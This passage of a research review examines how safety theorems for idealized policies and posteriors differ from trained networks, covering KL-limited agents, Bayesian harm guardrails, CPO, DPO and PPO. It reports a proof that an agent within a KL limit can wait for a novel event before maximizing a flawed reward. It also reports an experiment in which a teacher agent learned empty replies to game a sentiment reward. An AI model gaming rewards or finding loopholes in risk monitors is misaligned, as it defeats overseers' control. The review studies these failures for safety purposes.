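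A careful predictor can't set such probabilities to zero, because its data don't determine what people would do in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and then predicts actions that maximize a utility function U. If the extra code is Δ bits long, the second program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first until E happens, because both fit the data equally well.

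An agent can wait for E and then act as the longer programs predict. Its utility is almost optimal, and its divergence from the predictor is at most Δ bits. Δ depends on how much code it takes to describe U, E and the target level of utility. If Δ were 30 bits, the total divergence would be at most 21 nats, however long the agent continued. When U is an imperfect reward that developers don't want maximized, a KL limit above this level does not prevent the agent from maximizing it.

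As the trusted people provide more data, the simplest event that is still new becomes more complex, but the theorem shows that this happens extremely slowly. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, so the result doesn't directly describe any real language model.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations of up to 256 tokens. The Mixtral base model played the student and served as the reference policy. A sentiment model gave the agent more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone, and the agent's architecture capped its divergence from the reference policy at 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student often said nothing in return. The sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5, so the agent could collect many rewards through short exchanges.

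The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. After that, further empty replies were predictable and used little of the budget. With the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, although the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

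A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the predictor does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this, so they infer that the agent is further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment shows that an optimizer can push a language model into simple, unwanted behaviour within a modest KL limit. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are themselves simple. A silent teacher is also far less dangerous than the behaviour the theorem is about.

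Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, this probability is never above the true one, so a KL limit to this policy is at least as strict as the same limit to the trusted people's policy. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this policy for a large model.

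### Bounding harm with an exact posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that checks each proposed action. The guardrail keeps a posterior, which is the probability, given the data, of each theory of how the world works. Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest harm predicted by any theory it keeps is the bound. With α = 0.05, an example might be:

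| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted harm | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 9% | 40% | Yes |
| D | 1% | 90% | No |

The average prediction is 4.9%, but the bound is 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays within the bound for every action at all times, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. If the four theories were equally likely at the start, α = 0.05 would give a confidence of just under 80%. The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list, but it doesn't require independent observations, so it also covers data that an agent collects while changing its behaviour.

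The guardrail was tested on a simulated machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. All 1,024 possible theories were equally likely at first. For 95% confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

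For realistic problems, a network would have to estimate the posterior, and the bound is sensitive to errors in that estimate. In the table, if the network estimated theory C's probability at 4% instead of 9% and added the difference to theory A, C would no longer count as plausible and the bound would fall from 40% to 1%. A separate search for the most cautious plausible theory could also fail to find it.

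Bengio and colleagues list the estimation and the search among their open problems, along with how to correct conservatively for a network's errors. They also ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

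## How papers state, bound or omit the gap

Bengio and colleagues list the errors of an estimated posterior among their open problems, so readers are unlikely to mistake their theorem for a claim about a network. Other papers also substitute an idealized object for a fitted approximation, but less visibly. Six papers from the areas already covered illustrate the range, though they were hand-picked and so can't show how common each practice is.

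### Claims and theorems side by side

Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained problems have no duality gap. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, and Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model for helpfulness first and then for safety. *RECREG* describes a shield. Givens and colleagues introduced ConDR, which learns the boundary of a safe set.

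| Paper | Claim in the abstract | What the theorem covers | What the authors tested | Where they acknowledge the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | The result "basically holds" for good parametrizations, such as neural networks | All policies, and classes that nearly match every policy in every state | A table on a small grid, and coarser versions of it | Discussion |
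| Achiam and colleagues | Guarantees about behaviour "all throughout training" | An exactly solved update | Networks with approximate updates, estimated from samples | Introduction, implementation section and discussion |
| Rafailov and colleagues | The optimal policy "in closed form" | Any distribution over responses | Networks with up to 6 billion parameters | Appendix |
| Wachi and colleagues | Bounds on optimality and safety violations "under mild assumptions" | The exact optimum for estimated scores, if the true scores are linear in known features | A network with 7 billion parameters | Results section, as a possible cause of one finding |
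| *RECREG* | Rigorous guarantees in the tabular setting, and an outline of a deep version | Tables | Tables and networks | Abstract and the section on the deep version |
| Givens and colleagues | The exact solution that ConDR "trains toward" is a subsolution | That exact solution, and networks whose residual has a known bound everywhere | Networks | Abstract, theory section and conclusion |

Givens and colleagues state in the ConDR abstract that their main theorem concerns an exact solution, and they repeat this in the second-to-last sentence of their conclusion. In their abstract, by contrast, Paternain and colleagues give neural networks as an example of a good parametrization, and one of their section headings reads "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies". They write only in the discussion that most parametrizations in the literature "are not necessarily universal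 approximators of distributions". Their experiment contains no neural network, so it can't show whether the networks people use are good enough.

The CPO paper contains three versions of the update, and its claims apply to different ones. The first penalizes every step away from the current policy so heavily that the new policy is certain to meet the constraints if the old one does. Achiam and colleagues expected its steps to be too small in practice, so in the second version they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on step size, which allows a bounded violation. The third version, which they ran, approximates the second from samples.

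In the abstract of "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO), Achiam and colleagues refer to "near-constraint satisfaction", which fits the implemented program. In the related-work section, they write that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true only of the theoretical algorithm. In the discussion, they describe CPO as an algorithm that "approximates the theoretically-guaranteed algorithm", which is accurate for the program.

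"Constrained Policy Optimization" states in its implementation section that an update may produce a policy that breaks the cost limit because of approximation error. It therefore adds a recovery step and a "factor of safety", which increases the agent's cost by the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Most of the paper's learning curves show this stricter cost. A separate comparison uses the original cost and shows that the added term makes up for almost all of the approximation error.

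Other researchers can easily omit such qualifications when they cite a method. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) credits CPO with "theoretical guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction throughout all training". It then describes the linear and quadratic approximations without mentioning that the theorem does not cover the algorithm when it uses them.

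*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) explains in its abstract that the method finds the best update among all policies and then projects it onto the policies that the network can represent. The paper claims only an "approximate upper bound" on constraint violation.

The DPO paper uses stronger wording. Rafailov and colleagues write in the introduction that a simple loss can optimize the usual objective "exactly", and in the discussion that DPO works without "loss of generality". The "some model" in their theorem can be any distribution, and only the appendix mentions the unrestricted policy class. The limitations paragraph covers unfamiliar inputs, over-optimization and larger models, but not whether a network can represent the ideal policy.

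They could have measured part of the difference. They knew the true reward in the film-review test, so they could have estimated the ideal policy's reward by reweighting the reference model's responses by exp(r/β), at least for the larger values of β they tried. The results would then have shown how far DPO fell short of the ideal as well as how far it was ahead of PPO.

Assumptions described as "mild" may be hard to satisfy. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence "under mild assumptions", one of which is that reinforcement learning always comes within a fixed distance of the best possible policy for the current weights on the constraints. Wachi and colleagues assume that the true helpfulness and safety scores are exactly linear in a known set of features. Theorists often make this assumption because it simplifies the proof, but nobody has shown that human judgements of safety meet it.

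### Bounds, admissions and silence

The most useful bounds have constants that an engineer can calculate. Murray's limit on rounding error is one, since it follows from the network's weights and the number format. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, give another. Their algorithm estimates the value of actions under the worst transition probabilities within a set distance δ of those in training. To keep learning stable, it never lets one auxiliary variable fall below a floor ℓ. This lowers the worst-case estimate by at most

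√(1 + δ) × ℓ/2.

The designer chooses δ and ℓ. With δ = 1 and ℓ = 0.01, the error per update is at most 0.007. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total error is at most 0.7 by the contraction argument for exact iteration, while values can range from −100 to 100.

Other terms in the same bound are harder to calculate because the learner doesn't know how well the chosen features can represent the true values or how quickly the data-collecting policy moves through all the states. The bound also implies that halving the error can take 64 times as much data, even if the features are good enough.

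CPO's bound has a similar problem. It contains the largest change in expected cost at any state under the new policy, and samples from the old policy can't establish a maximum over all states. In Wachi and colleagues' bound on safety violations, the unknown term is an average over the responses of the ideal policy, which nobody has. Each response in this average carries a factor of e^(2Γ/β), where Γ is the combined uncertainty about the scores and about the weight given to safety. They used β = 0.1 when they trained for helpfulness first. If Γ is 0.5, the factor is about 22,000. Such a bound can't certify a model, but designers can use it to see what to worry about, such as the fact that halving β squares the factor.

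Some authors say where their theory stops applying. Mandal and colleagues tested a neural version of their algorithm and labelled it "outside the finite-time theory". Their table of the closest earlier guarantees lists the data each one needs and the kind of function approximation it covers. One entry notes that the theory is tabular and that the neural version is empirical. Such brief statements prevent the misunderstanding that followed CPO. *RECREG* is less specific. It says that the tabular results "still hold under the assumption of a suitably accurate dynamics", but gives no figure for how accurate the learned networks are.

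Experiments can take the place of a bound if they measure the property in the theorem. In its tabular experiments, *RECREG* plots the required safety probability next to the measured one, so readers can see where the method falls short. Wachi and colleagues proved a bound on how far the average safety score can fall below a threshold. In their main experiment, however, they had GPT-4 compare their models' answers with the original model's on 129 harmless prompts and 83 prompts likely to provoke unsafe answers. A model with a high win rate in this comparison is safer than the original, but its average safety score could still be below the threshold.

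They also tested a practical variant that averages the weights of two networks, one trained for helpfulness and one retrained with a strong emphasis on safety. It performed well, but the theorems do not cover averaged weights.

Omission is the hardest of these practices to interpret. Wachi and colleagues list model size, computing cost and the need for good data among their limitations, but not the assumption of linear scores. They state that assumption openly in the theory section, but a reader who looks for weaknesses only in the limitations paragraph will miss it.

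### Measuring the difference in policy-gradient methods

Two older studies directly compared the theory of policy-gradient methods with their implementation. These methods repeatedly adjust a network in the direction that should increase its reward most. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), on which CPO builds, limits the KL divergence between successive policies. PPO instead clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action, so that moving the ratio beyond a set range does not improve the objective.

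Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested three parts of the theory on simulated robots:

- They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the usual number. The estimates were poorly correlated with the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. It got worse as training progressed, although the agents kept improving.
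- They checked the value network on new data from a walking task. It predicted its training targets well, but its estimates were off by about 50% from the true values. It was still useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.
- They compared the objective that the algorithms optimize with the true reward. The two agreed early in training, but later many steps that improved the objective reduced the reward. Far more samples largely solved this problem for TRPO. With PPO, the steps still led to lower reward.

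Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the source of PPO's success. They found nine features in the standard PPO code that its paper hardly mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained agents on two tasks with every combination of four of these features, using five random seeds and a range of learning rates. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and network initialization each made a large difference. Adding or removing such features affected the final reward more than switching between PPO and TRPO.

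They also found that PPO did not keep the probability ratios within its clipping range. At the start of an update the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step moves a ratio past the range in the direction that increases the objective, the gradient of its term becomes zero, so that term does not pull the ratio back. TRPO did keep the KL divergence within its limit, but only on average over the states it sampled. The theory behind TRPO requires a limit at every state.

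These results describe implementations from 2018 to 2020, and both studies measured reward, not safety costs. CPO estimates the gradient of the cost from samples in much the same way, so its predictions of cost could be just as unreliable. Wagner and colleagues' more recent comparison of predicted and achieved cost doesn't show whether they are, because it couldn't detect sampling error.

### What an ideal-case theorem is worth

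Several of these papers suggest that theorems about idealized objects are good guides to design. Before CPO, researchers had mostly chosen the form of TRPO's limit heuristically, and Achiam and colleagues' bound gave a principled reason for it. Givens and colleagues derived two features of ConDR from the definition of a subsolution, including an architecture that can't give a state a value above its current margin. When they removed this feature, collisions in the three-variable aircraft problem rose from 0% to 9%.

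The other is the safety margin ε. If the residual is at most −ε everywhere, the learned value provably remains safe under errors of up to ε in the model of the aircraft's motion. The trained networks don't meet this condition everywhere. Givens and colleagues nevertheless retrained them with four different margins, then made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. Collision rates stayed steady until the relative change in speed roughly equaled the margin, and then rose.

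A theorem can also reveal approximation error when its prediction fails. According to Wachi and colleagues' theory, training for helpfulness and then safety gives the same policy as the reverse order. The order made little difference in most of their experiments, but at one setting the results diverged noticeably. They have no definite explanation, but suggest that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy or that DPO may not have reached its optimum.

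The argument against relying on such theorems is that a method can succeed for reasons outside its theory. Agents improved with gradient estimates that hardly resembled the true gradient, and much of PPO's advantage came from details of the code. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the theory describes the trained system. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that researchers should either develop methods that follow the theory more closely or build a theory of the methods that work. Either way, the first step they proposed is to find out exactly where theory and methods diverge.

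This objection is decisive for someone deciding whether to deploy a system. The ConDR theorems were useful because they led to a better network, but that network still allowed collisions in the harder tests. A theorem about the ideal can justify choosing one design over another, but it provides no assurance about a particular network until someone has examined it.

A reader who wants to know what a theorem implies for a deployed system should look for five things:

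- The object. CPO's theorem already allows neural networks, so the open question is whether the program solves the update exactly.
- The distance between the ideal and the deployed object. An average KL divergence can be small even if the policies differ completely in a rare state.
- The distribution over which the authors measured that distance. Givens and colleagues sampled states and times uniformly, but a safety filter matters most near the boundary.
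- The constants. If a bound contains a maximum over all states or an average under an unknown policy, nobody can calculate it from the training data.
- Who checked the assumptions, and how. Scholl and colleagues found a false one in a published safety proof.
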